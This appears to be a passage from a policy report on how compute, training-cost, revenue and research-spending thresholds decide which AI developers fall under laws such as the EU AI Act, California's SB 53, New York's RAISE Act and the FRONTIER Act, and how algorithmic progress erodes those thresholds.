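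Pilz and colleagues allow for exceptions. A specialised model can be dangerous without being large, and they note that the protein-structure model AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. Followers can also catch up where extra performance stops being useful. But leaders can extend their advantage by spending more each year and keeping their methods secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how low-budget developers catch up, accepts that secrecy could slow them substantially but finds that they still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared.

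The 2025 estimates by Ho and colleagues suggest that a developer with a fixed amount of compute would improve its models by about 0.3 points a year on their scale through better methods alone, while the leading models improve by 0.55. The developer would fall about five and a half months further behind the leaders each year, but it would still eventually match any capability they had already reached.

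The measured gaps between the frontier and the models behind it were short in 2026. Most of the evidence concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

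The gap is wider for some dangerous skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, six to seven months behind the frontier. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months in the same field. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, so a gap of four months on public tests may really be seven or eight.

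An open-weight model may still take a lot of compute to train, so these gaps don't directly show what a developer below the bar can do. The most useful example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka puts three months behind the frontier. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it has 3 trillion parameters. If it uses 3% of them for each token, as Moonshot's Kimi K2 did, pretraining would pass the European bar of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 19 trillion tokens and the American bar of 10²⁶ after about 185 trillion. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3.1 Pro is probably near or above the European bar and well below the American one.

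Chinese developers as a group have been further behind. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. This fits the prediction that large investors reach new capabilities first, but their lead in compute has kept them ahead by months rather than years.

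### Capability that a FLOP count misses

General algorithmic progress alone does not easily explain the three-month gap. R1 approached the performance of OpenAI's o1 on some tests within months of o1's release. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1's training compute is right, R1 used about a tenth as much, and o1 was above the European bar while R1 was well below it.

Part of the explanation is probably distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model's FLOP count leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to distil its reasoning into another model. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one five-thousandth of R1's training compute. The resulting model scored 94.3% on a test of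 competition mathematics, against 97.3% for R1, and 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, against 71.5%.

Those comparisons overstate the benefit of distillation, because the student was already a capable model before it saw any of R1's output, and because gains on a few tests may not carry over to other tasks. Smaller students also retain much less of the teacher's ability. A version with 1.5 billion parameters answered only 33.8% of the science questions correctly. Epoch AI tentatively thinks distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. Distillation also requires access to the teacher. If a leading company kept its most dangerous model in-house, imitators couldn't use it as a teacher unless someone stole the weights.

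Developers also get more from each FLOP by following pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on this later stage and used a smaller model. GPT-5 still scores 0.56 points higher on the scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 tests, equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. A regulator ranking the two models by training compute would wrongly treat GPT-4.5 as the more capable one.

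California's law counts this later training, since its total includes fine-tuning. But Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times as much pretraining compute. A developer could therefore match an older kind of model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP while using close to 10²⁵. This gap may shrink as companies spend more compute on reinforcement learning, because that raises the total.

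Fine-tuning someone else's model saves even more compute. It typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Once a developer releases the weights of a model whose safeguards suppressed a dangerous capability, the cost of training such a model no longer limits who can have one.

Computation done when people use a model doesn't count towards any of the training thresholds. A model can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and select the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that enough computation of this kind could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it. Performance on one reasoning test kept rising as the compute used grew 10,000-fold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*,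 likewise call training compute an imprecise measure of what a model can do.

Many models stop improving beyond a certain amount of computation per task, and Ord doubts that a model at GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times more without a great deal of further research. The user also has to pay for the extra computation on every task, whereas a developer pays for training once. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the cost is sometimes comparable to that of a small training run. A small developer might therefore reach a dangerous level on a few tasks without being able to offer it to millions of customers. But a few tasks might be enough to do harm, for example by designing a pathogen.

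*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who draws the broadest conclusion from problems like these. She writes that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and predicts that fixed thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. The evidence supports her claim about uncertainty better than her prediction about thresholds. Compute still predicts fairly well who will reach a new capability first, but it predicts poorly who can repeat it a year later.

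### How far apart the two counts can be

About five developers had probably trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026. At least three others, Moonshot, Amazon and Z.ai, had models within about seven months of the frontier on some measure, and none of them is publicly known to have crossed that bar. If the leading models of early 2026 had been dangerous, at least eight developers could have built something similar by the end of the year. Yudkowsky guessed that five more developers would follow the first within two years, but on these figures they would need less time.

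The difference grows if algorithms keep improving. Suppose every developer's compute stays constant, so five remain above 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose also that each tenfold range below the bar contains ten developers, as the range between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ did in mid-2025, and that good methods spread to all of them. After three years, the number able to build what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would be 5 + 10 × log₁₀(*a*³).

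| Yearly factor *a* | Developers above 10²⁶ | Developers able to match today's 10²⁶ model in three years | Years until what takes 10²⁷ today takes 10²⁶ | Years until what takes 10²⁸ today takes 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 5 | 11 | 5.1 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 19 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 35 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The third column may be too low, because the lower ranges probably contain more than ten developers. It may also be too high, because some of those developers would lack the skilled staff or data, and the leaders could keep their best methods secret. Cheaper chips and larger budgets would raise both counts.

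The last two columns apply if today's largest models are still harmless. If a dangerous model would take 10²⁸ FLOP to train with current methods, the five developers above the bar outnumber those able to build one, since no developer is publicly known to have done a run that large. A bar at 10²⁶ FLOP would then catch everyone who trained such a model from scratch for the next four years if algorithms improve threefold a year, or for two years if they improve tenfold. Distillation and heavy computation at the time of use could shorten both periods, because each lets a developer reach a capability with less training compute than the formula assumes.

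## Does the bar have to keep moving, and in which direction?

A government has to raise a compute threshold over time to keep the same number of developers above it, but lower it to keep covering a given level of capability. On past trends, the ratio between these two thresholds grows by a factor of 12 to 15 every year. No compute threshold now in force has changed since its adoption.

### Two aims that pull apart

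The largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, and the compute needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold a year on the most common estimate. Suppose a regulator starts with a bar of 10²⁶ FLOP. To keep the bar in the same proportion to a largest run that grows 4.6-fold a year, the regulator must raise it to 4.6 × 10²⁶ after one year and to about 10²⁸ after three. To keep covering models as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP today, the regulator must lower it to 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and to 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. The first bar would be 14 times the second after one year and 2,600 times the second after three.

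The gap also widens at other growth rates. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the gap would widen 46-fold annually. If algorithms improve threefold and the frontier grows only as fast as the supply of chips, which tripled worldwide in 2025 and quadrupled at OpenAI, the gap would widen nine- to twelvefold. With threefold growth in chips and the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress, about 1.6-fold, the gap would still widen nearly fivefold a year.

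To keep the number of developers constant, the bar has to rise about as fast as the compute of the developers closest to it, which may differ from the growth of the largest run. At the end of 2023, three developers had reached 10²⁵ FLOP. To leave only three above it in mid-2025, the bar would have had to be between 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, a rise of 2.9 to 4.6 times a year. If developers' budgets now grow 70% a year and chips improve 1.3-fold a year, their compute grows only 2.2-fold a year, and the bar would only need to rise at that rate.

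The table compares four policies over three years. It starts from five developers above 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026 and assumes ten more in each tenfold range of compute below that. Each year, every developer's compute grows 2.2-fold and algorithms improve threefold.

| What the regulator does each year | Bar at the end of 2029 | Developers above it | Bar relative to the compute that today's 10²⁶ capability will then need |
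|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it 4.6-fold, in line with the past growth of the largest run | 9.7 × 10²⁷ | 5 or fewer | 2,600 times higher |
| Raises it 2.2-fold, in line with developers' compute | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 5 | 290 times higher |
| Leaves it alone | 10²⁶ | 15 | 27 times higher |
| Lowers it threefold, in line with algorithms | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 30 | Equal |

In every row, about thirty developers can build a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations today, unless the rules deter some of them. Raising the threshold keeps the official count at five by excluding the other 25.

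### A bar tied to the largest run

Regulators can move the bar by hand or write a rule that moves it automatically. Heim and Koessler give the example of a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model to date. Kumar and Manning describe how such a rule might work. The regulator would look up the largest existing run, and for the next three months the duties would apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. Developers would then know the threshold for three months at a time, but some training runs last longer than that, so a developer could start a run expecting to be above the bar and finish below it.

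Kumar and Manning also forecast how many new models a year would fall under a bar of this kind between 2025 and 2028.

| Models covered | Median, new models a year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of about 3 of the largest run | 6–8 | 2–17 |
| Within a factor of 10 | 14–16 | 6–35 |
| Within a factor of about 32 | 20–24 | 11–55 |

The medians barely change over the four years, but the median cumulative number of models above a fixed bar of 10²⁶ FLOP rises from 7 to 81.

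The reason is easiest to see with a little algebra. Let *T* be all the compute that goes into training released models in a year, and let *s* be the share of it that the largest run takes, so that the largest run is *sT*. In Kumar and Manning's data, models within a factor of ten of the largest run use about 90% of the total, or 0.9*T*. If their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average one is 0.39 times as large as the largest run. The number of models is then about

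0.9*T* ÷ (0.39 × *sT*) = 2.3/*s*.

*T* cancels out, so when the world's training compute quadruples, the largest run and the models near it all become four times as large, but their number stays the same. Kumar and Manning draw *s* from a range of 5% to 50%, centred on about 16%, which gives roughly 15 models. Their forecast range is wide largely because nobody knows how dominant the largest run will be.

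The median therefore stays stable mostly because the forecast assumes that *s* has no trend after 2025. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train at the largest scales, so they chose a distribution that favours low values of *s*, but they use the same distribution for all four years. If *s* kept falling, the number of models would keep rising. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run has also varied more in the past than it does in the forecast, from 7 in 2020 to 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

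Their figure for 2024 shows what can happen when the largest run stops growing. They took GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as the largest model of that year, although it was smaller than the largest of 2023. As other developers caught up, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest rose to a median of 31, about twice the level they forecast for later years. Something similar may have happened since. The largest publicly known run has been Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for 17 months, so a bar set at a tenth of the largest known run would have stayed at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and let in more developers over that time, as any fixed bar does.

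To avoid this, a regulator would have to find out how large the leading companies' undisclosed training runs are, which California's transparency reports don't include. Oddly, the rule would also let a company free all its competitors from their duties by training a model ten times as large as any before it.

A bar at a tenth of the largest run looks as if it would keep the number of developers small. Five developers had reached 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, when Grok 4 came out. In 2024, 11 developers released 18 models above the European bar. At the same number of models per developer, Kumar and Manning's 15 models a year would imply about nine developers. Old models drop below the bar as it rises, so a developer that stops training at the frontier eventually drops out too, and the total is close to the number of active developers.

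But a rising bar stops covering dangerous capabilities as well as developers. Suppose the largest training run today produces a dangerous model, the bar starts at a tenth of that run's compute and rises 4.6-fold a year, and the compute needed to repeat the result falls threefold a year. After ten and a half months, another developer can build an equally dangerous model while staying below the bar. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year instead, this takes about seven months. Open-weight developers were about four months behind the frontier on average in 2026, so the first imitators would probably still be covered. Those that came a year later would not, and there would be more of them.

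Kumar and Manning accept that the choice between the two kinds of bar depends on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute amount of compute or from its position relative to the frontier. Relative position is a reasonable criterion when the worry is unexpected capabilities, because nobody has seen what a model larger than all previous ones can do. For a known danger, such as help with making a pathogen, the absolute amount of compute matters more.

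### Why raise it?

Belfield describes the 10²⁶ bar as "intended to rise over time", so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. The argument rests mainly on cost and on what governments can manage. If frontier runs keep getting more expensive, only the largest technology companies and their partners will be able to afford them, and regulators can concentrate on five to ten companies. Belfield thinks a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is possible by 2030. A bar at a tenth of that would be 200 times the present American one. Belfield concedes that this approach becomes much less attractive if algorithms improve significantly, or if developers can spread a run over many sites. The first condition matters because, by almost every estimate, algorithms have improved significantly.

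Heim and Koessler are more cautious and say it is "not obvious" which way a threshold should move. Their main reason to expect a rise is that regulators set the first thresholds as a precaution, without knowing whether models trained with 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP were dangerous. As evidence comes in that models of a given size are fairly harmless, the rules can stop covering them. They also point to the burden on start-ups and universities, which increasingly exceed a fixed threshold, and to the cost of supervising them.

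Heim and Koessler find some support for a rising threshold in the wording of the EU's AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, without giving a date. They read this as referring to whichever models are most advanced at the time, in which case the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP ought to rise with the frontier.

Of these reasons, only the evidence of harmlessness suggests that a higher bar is equally safe. Cheaper chips let more developers reach a given amount of compute, but they don't make a model trained with that amount less dangerous. Heim and Koessler say explicitly that a regulator who raises the bar because of cheaper chips is accepting more risk in exchange for lower costs. A government could instead hire more staff and lighten the duties on less risky models, which Kumar and Manning list as the alternative to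 narrowing the rules.

The main problem with a rising bar is that it stops covering a capability just as more developers become able to build it, many of them with less money for safety and security than the leaders. A model that could cause a catastrophe when it was new can still do so after someone else has trained a larger one.

Heim and Koessler's partial answer is that algorithmic progress sets an upper limit on how fast the bar needs to fall, and that society may adapt in the meantime. Malicious users may become rarer or less capable, and defenders can use the same models. This argument seems reasonable for attacks on software, where the first developer to find a flaw can often get it fixed before others find it. It is less convincing for biological weapons, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests as a possible case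 where attack stays much cheaper than defence.

### Why lower it?

That draft treaty, which MIRI published in November 2025, starts with a much lower threshold than any current law. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². At the November 2026 price of an H100, runs of those sizes cost about $2 million and $20,000. The treaty would also limit further training of models that existed before it to 10²³ FLOP, because developers could otherwise keep improving the large models they already have.

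Several existing models are already above the ban's compute threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. MIRI deliberately set the threshold below the frontier because it expects better algorithms to make models of that size much more capable before any treaty takes effect. It cites arms control as precedent. The limits in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 obliged the major naval powers to scrap dozens of warships.

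Other treaty proposals set the ban at different levels. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements and verification, finds four that name a training cap. The caps are 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and, in two cases, 10²⁷ FLOP. The two proposals with the highest caps would start licensing or monitoring at 10²⁵, where the European bar is now. The highest caps are a thousand times the lowest, a gap equal to more than six years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year. So even among people who agree that governments should ban large training runs, the disagreement over the starting level is larger than the change that several years of adjustment would make.

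MIRI's draft sets no schedule for lowering the bar. It notes that if algorithms improved threefold a year, the smallest chip cluster that inspectors need to watch would shrink by the same factor. Monitoring would start with every cluster that has more computing power than 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s need about 18 days for a run of 10²² FLOP and five years for one of 10²⁴. With threefold progress a year, the limit would have to fall to a single H100 within two and a half years. Eventually inspectors would have to watch ordinary home computers, which the draft describes as doubtful in practice and morally undesirable.

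The prohibited level would have to fall just as quickly to cover the same capability, from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, or in two years if algorithms improve tenfold a year. At that point the treaty would forbid training runs that cost $20,000, which many universities, small companies and individuals could afford.

In its draft, MIRI proposes restricting research that reduces the compute needed for a given capability, since that research is why the bar has to fall. Inspectors would approve only training methods on an official list, and governments would check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. If the restrictions worked perfectly, the compute needed would stop falling and the bar could stay where it was.

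This would be an extraordinary thing to enforce, and enforcement would have to work almost all the time because progress can come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed for a given result 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery made in secret would immediately leave the bar about seven times too high.

The laws now in force in California and the EU contain nothing like a research ban, so a government that wanted them to keep covering the same capability would have to lower the bar. A bar that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP has more room to fall than the treaty's, since cutting it threefold a year would take more than eight years to bring it to 10²². But the number of developers under the rules would grow every year, which is the opposite of what Belfield wants and hard to defend politically. The technology investor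 David Sacks is already objecting to a bar of 10²⁵ in Anthropic's draft federal bill, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

### Who can change a bar, and how fast?

The European Commission has the most direct power to change the threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Under Article 97, they have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three.

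The European Commission has been considering a change to the threshold since at least the summer of 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. A threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have excluded Mistral, the only EU developer on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, and left five American companies above it.

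In October 2025 the Commission's research service published an outside study on the threshold, in which Erben, Negele and colleagues proposed regular reviews and continuous assessment by regulators and experts (*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). By February 2026 the review of the threshold was one of the Commission's priorities for the year, while work on the other criteria for systemic risk had become a lower priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change and that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the following months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

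The EU's threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP after other parts of the AI Act were amended in July 2026, and no delegated act appears to have changed it since. The largest known training run has grown tenfold since negotiators agreed on the number in December 2023. The compute needed to match a 10²⁵ FLOP model, falling threefold a year, has dropped to about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP over the same three years. The EU would therefore have to raise the threshold about tenfold to restore its original distance from the frontier, or lower it 27-fold to cover the same capability.

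The European Commission can correct part of this by designating individual models below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, according to its *Article 51* page. But someone has to notice those models first, and a compute threshold is useful largely because it identifies models before anyone has tested them.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal among the amendments that narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether and how to update the definitions. Only the Legislature can act on the advice. If it passed an amendment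 in 2027 on the same timetable as SB 53, which became law in the autumn and took effect in January, the new definitions would apply from January 2028.

The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise the bar but not lower it. Under the July text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could "increase" the compute threshold, as well as the revenue and spending thresholds for the higher tiers. The official would have to choose the level that best covers developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, while taking account of advances in algorithms. Those advances are a reason to lower the bar, but setting it below 10²⁶ FLOP would take a new act of Congress.

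The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years. Any increase would require public notice and comment, and would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule was published. The bill is moving slowly. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee to take it up in September 2026. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

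MIRI's draft treaty has the fastest procedure. The head of its technical body could change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's governing council approved it. The council's only initial members would be the United States and China, each with a veto.

The next table sets these delays against the past growth of the largest run, 4.6-fold a year, and algorithmic progress of threefold a year.

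| Procedure | Delay | Growth of the largest run meanwhile | Fall in compute needed for a given capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, emergency change | None, but it lapses after 30 days without approval | 1.1-fold in 30 days | 1.1-fold in 30 days |
| EU delegated act | 3 to 6 months after the Commission adopts it | 1.5- to 2.1-fold | 1.3- to 1.7-fold |
| FRONTIER Act, after a final rule | At least 180 days | 2.1-fold | 1.7-fold |
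| California, after the first recommendation | About a year | 4.6-fold | 3-fold |
| FRONTIER Act, with a full two-year gap between reviews | At least two and a half years | 45-fold | 16-fold |

Heim and Koessler recommend checking at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs to change. The EU's formal procedure could come reasonably close to keeping up if the Commission used it every year. So far, the delay has come before that procedure begins. More than 16 months have passed since Bertuzzi reported the plan to brief member states. On the past trend, the largest training run would have grown more than sevenfold in that time. Biden's executive order also called for regular updates, but it did not last long enough to receive any.

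## Do revenue and spending tests keep the number smaller than compute tests?

Revenue and spending tests have not kept the number smaller than compute tests so far. The five developers that have probably trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) all exceed California's revenue threshold of $500 million a year, with xAI counted as part of SpaceX. Tests based on money should make more difference over time, because cheaper chips let developers reach a compute threshold without earning or spending more. However, a revenue test can miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, and a fixed dollar threshold becomes a poor indicator of dangerous capabilities even faster than a fixed FLOP threshold does.

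### Four things a law can measure

A law can base its threshold for regulating developers on the FLOP used in a training run, the dollar cost of that run, the company's revenue or its total spending on AI research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, recommends comparing thresholds by when the figure becomes known, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it.

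| Test | When the developer knows the figure | Who else can check it | What brings more developers over a fixed figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | Before training, from its own plans | Whoever runs or monitors the data centre | Cheaper chips and larger budgets |
| Cost of a training run | Before training, roughly | An auditor who can see the chip contracts | Larger budgets |
| Company revenue | After the year ends | Auditors and tax authorities, and the public if the company is listed | Growing sales |
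| AI research spending | After the year ends, or earlier from a budget | Auditors, if the law defines AI research clearly | Larger budgets |

Revenue is the easiest of the four to check, since companies already have to account for it. This matters because the working group found that an earlier New York AI rule let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and few visibly complied. But California's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a start-up whose sales jump from $100 million to $5 billion within a year has only the lighter duties until the following January.

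The cost of a training run is harder to compare between companies. At late November 2026 rental prices, $100 million bought about 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s but only 2.1 × 10²⁵ on H200s, and a company that owns its chips pays no rent. Legislators could reduce this problem by setting one market price for every company to use. They would also have to decide which costs count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes accounting standards that leave less room for gaming and don't discourage companies from reducing risks. If safety testing counted towards the total, for example, a developer just below the threshold could stay there by doing less of it.

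Research spending is also hard to define. Google and Amazon employ many engineers who work partly on AI and partly on other products, and a regulator would have to decide how much of their pay to count.

### Where the dollar figures came from

SB 1047 started with only a compute threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recounts that critics' most common complaint was that the threshold would cover far more than frontier models as compute got cheaper. In response, legislators added a condition that training cost more than $100 million. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs more than that, so the condition would have excluded hardly anyone at first. It would start to exclude developers once the price fell below $1.44 an hour.

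SB 53 also had only a compute threshold until the summer of 2025. On 7 July, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* gave example cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in research or capital spending. Nine days later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out an amendment adding a $100 million revenue condition, citing Anthropic for the figure. The stated purpose was to avoid overburdening small start-ups. By September the figure had risen to $500 million, a change the committee attributes to the concerns of the bill's opponents.

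The first figure came from a company that the law would regulate, and the second from a political compromise. Neither is based on evidence about which companies are dangerous. The increase doesn't seem to matter at present, because no developer publicly known to be above 10²⁶ FLOP has revenue between $100 million and $500 million.

New York moved from a cost test to a revenue test. Under the original RAISE Act, a frontier model had to use more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that a "large developer" had to have spent over $5 million on a single frontier model and over $100 million on such models in total. The amendments Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced these tests with California's two thresholds.

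Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". Her objection supports writing clearer definitions and matching California's, but it doesn't show that revenue is a better guide to risk than cost. The switch from cost to revenue also changed who has the heavier duties. A laboratory with one $200 million training run and no sales would have been a large developer under the original act but isn't one under the amended act.

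The amendments also removed a clause that, according to JD Supra, counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. At the November 2026 price of an H100, $5 million buys about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fortieth of the general threshold, so the clause could have covered some capable models that fall below that threshold. But distilling the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model takes only about $1,600 of compute, far below the clause's minimum. A developer also still had to spend $100 million on frontier models to count as large, so the clause would have added more models than developers.

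### Why a dollar bar drifts more slowly

Suppose a developer rented A100 chips for $1.50 an hour in 2023, a plausible price for a large contract. At 40% of its top speed, an A100 does about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour, so $100 million bought 67 million chip-hours and about 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At $2.95 an hour in November 2026, the same sum buys 34 million hours on H100s, which are more than three times as fast. The developer therefore gets about 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1.6 times as much.

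The result depends heavily on the 2023 rental price. $100 million would have bought 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP that year at $1 an hour, but only 2.2 × 10²⁵ at $2. Rising rental prices in 2026 also limited the growth in how much computation $100 million buys. If computation per dollar had grown 1.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI expects for new chips, $100 million would buy 2.2 times as much after three years.

A fixed dollar bar therefore works like a FLOP bar that rises as chips improve. In the earlier budget model, the number of developers above a fixed FLOP bar grows by a factor of (*gh*)^*α* a year, where *h* is the growth of computation per dollar. With a dollar bar, the factor is only *g*^*α*, because better chips don't give a developer more money to spend.

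The next table compares a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with a threshold of $205 million, the cost of such a run on H100s at November 2026 prices. Both cases start with five developers and span five years. The ranges cover the same three assumptions as before about the distribution of budgets.

| Scenario | Developers above the FLOP bar | Developers above the dollar bar |
|---|---|---|
| Flat budgets | 10–14 | 5 |
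| Budgets grow 70% a year | 22–119 | 17–42 |

A dollar threshold covers fewer developers than a compute threshold, but it keeps the number at five only if budgets stop growing. Otherwise, legislators have to keep raising the dollar threshold too, by 70% a year in the second scenario.

A spending test can also cover smaller training runs for a while. When chip rents rise 30%, as they did in early 2026, $100 million buys 23% less computation, so smaller runs reach the threshold. A developer could then become subject to the law because chips were scarce, without doing anything more dangerous.

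The number of developers above a revenue or research-spending threshold also changes over time, but with company finances instead of with chips. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual pace of more than $47 billion by May 2026, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). That is more than 94 times California's $500 million threshold, but Anthropic was already above it, so any increase in the number depends on how fast smaller companies grow. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations in the United States, told WIRED it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED's reporter thinks a handful of promising start-ups arguably could. Both may be right, since a company with $500 million in sales is a start-up only in a loose sense.

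A fixed dollar threshold keeps the official number of developers smaller than a fixed compute threshold does, partly because it leaves out more of the developers that can match today's 10²⁶ FLOP models. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, and chips deliver 1.3 times as much compute per dollar each year, the cost of that capability falls 3.9-fold a year. After three years, a dollar threshold set at today's cost of 10²⁶ FLOP would be 59 times the cost of matching those models, while a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would be 27 times the compute needed.

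### Which developers each test covers

The next table applies each test separately to five developers as of late 2026. Most of the training-run entries are inferences, because none of these companies has published how much compute it used to train its largest model.

| Developer | Model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Run costing over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million | AI research over $1 billion a year |
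|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | None publicly known | None publicly known | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Probably | Probably | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not known | Not known | Probably not | Possibly |
| Moonshot | Probably not | Probably not | Not known | Probably not |

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest example of a developer that a revenue test could miss. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024, and by 2025 it had raised about $3 billion without putting a product on sale. It has not disclosed any training runs, but it could probably afford a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about 7% of the money it had raised.

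If it did such a run, it would have only SB 53's lighter duties, and it would need a transparency report only if it made the model available to others. This is an awkward gap in a law about catastrophic risk. A company that keeps its most capable model in-house earns nothing from selling it, but the model could still escape the company's control or be stolen.

Moonshot probably falls below most of the tests because it works cheaply. If its Kimi K3.1 Pro took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the run would have cost about $41 million at the November price of an H100. A $100 million cost test and the American FLOP threshold would both miss it, but the European threshold would cover it.

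A revenue test of $500 million would have removed Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of twelve developers at 10²⁵ FLOP. All three are start-ups with far lower sales. The test would have kept the oil company Aramco, whose revenue has almost nothing to do with its one model on the list. It is less clear whether Anthropic and xAI met the test that year, though both are well above $500 million now. The test would have cut the list by at least a quarter, mostly by removing young companies.

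### Regulating the company instead of the model

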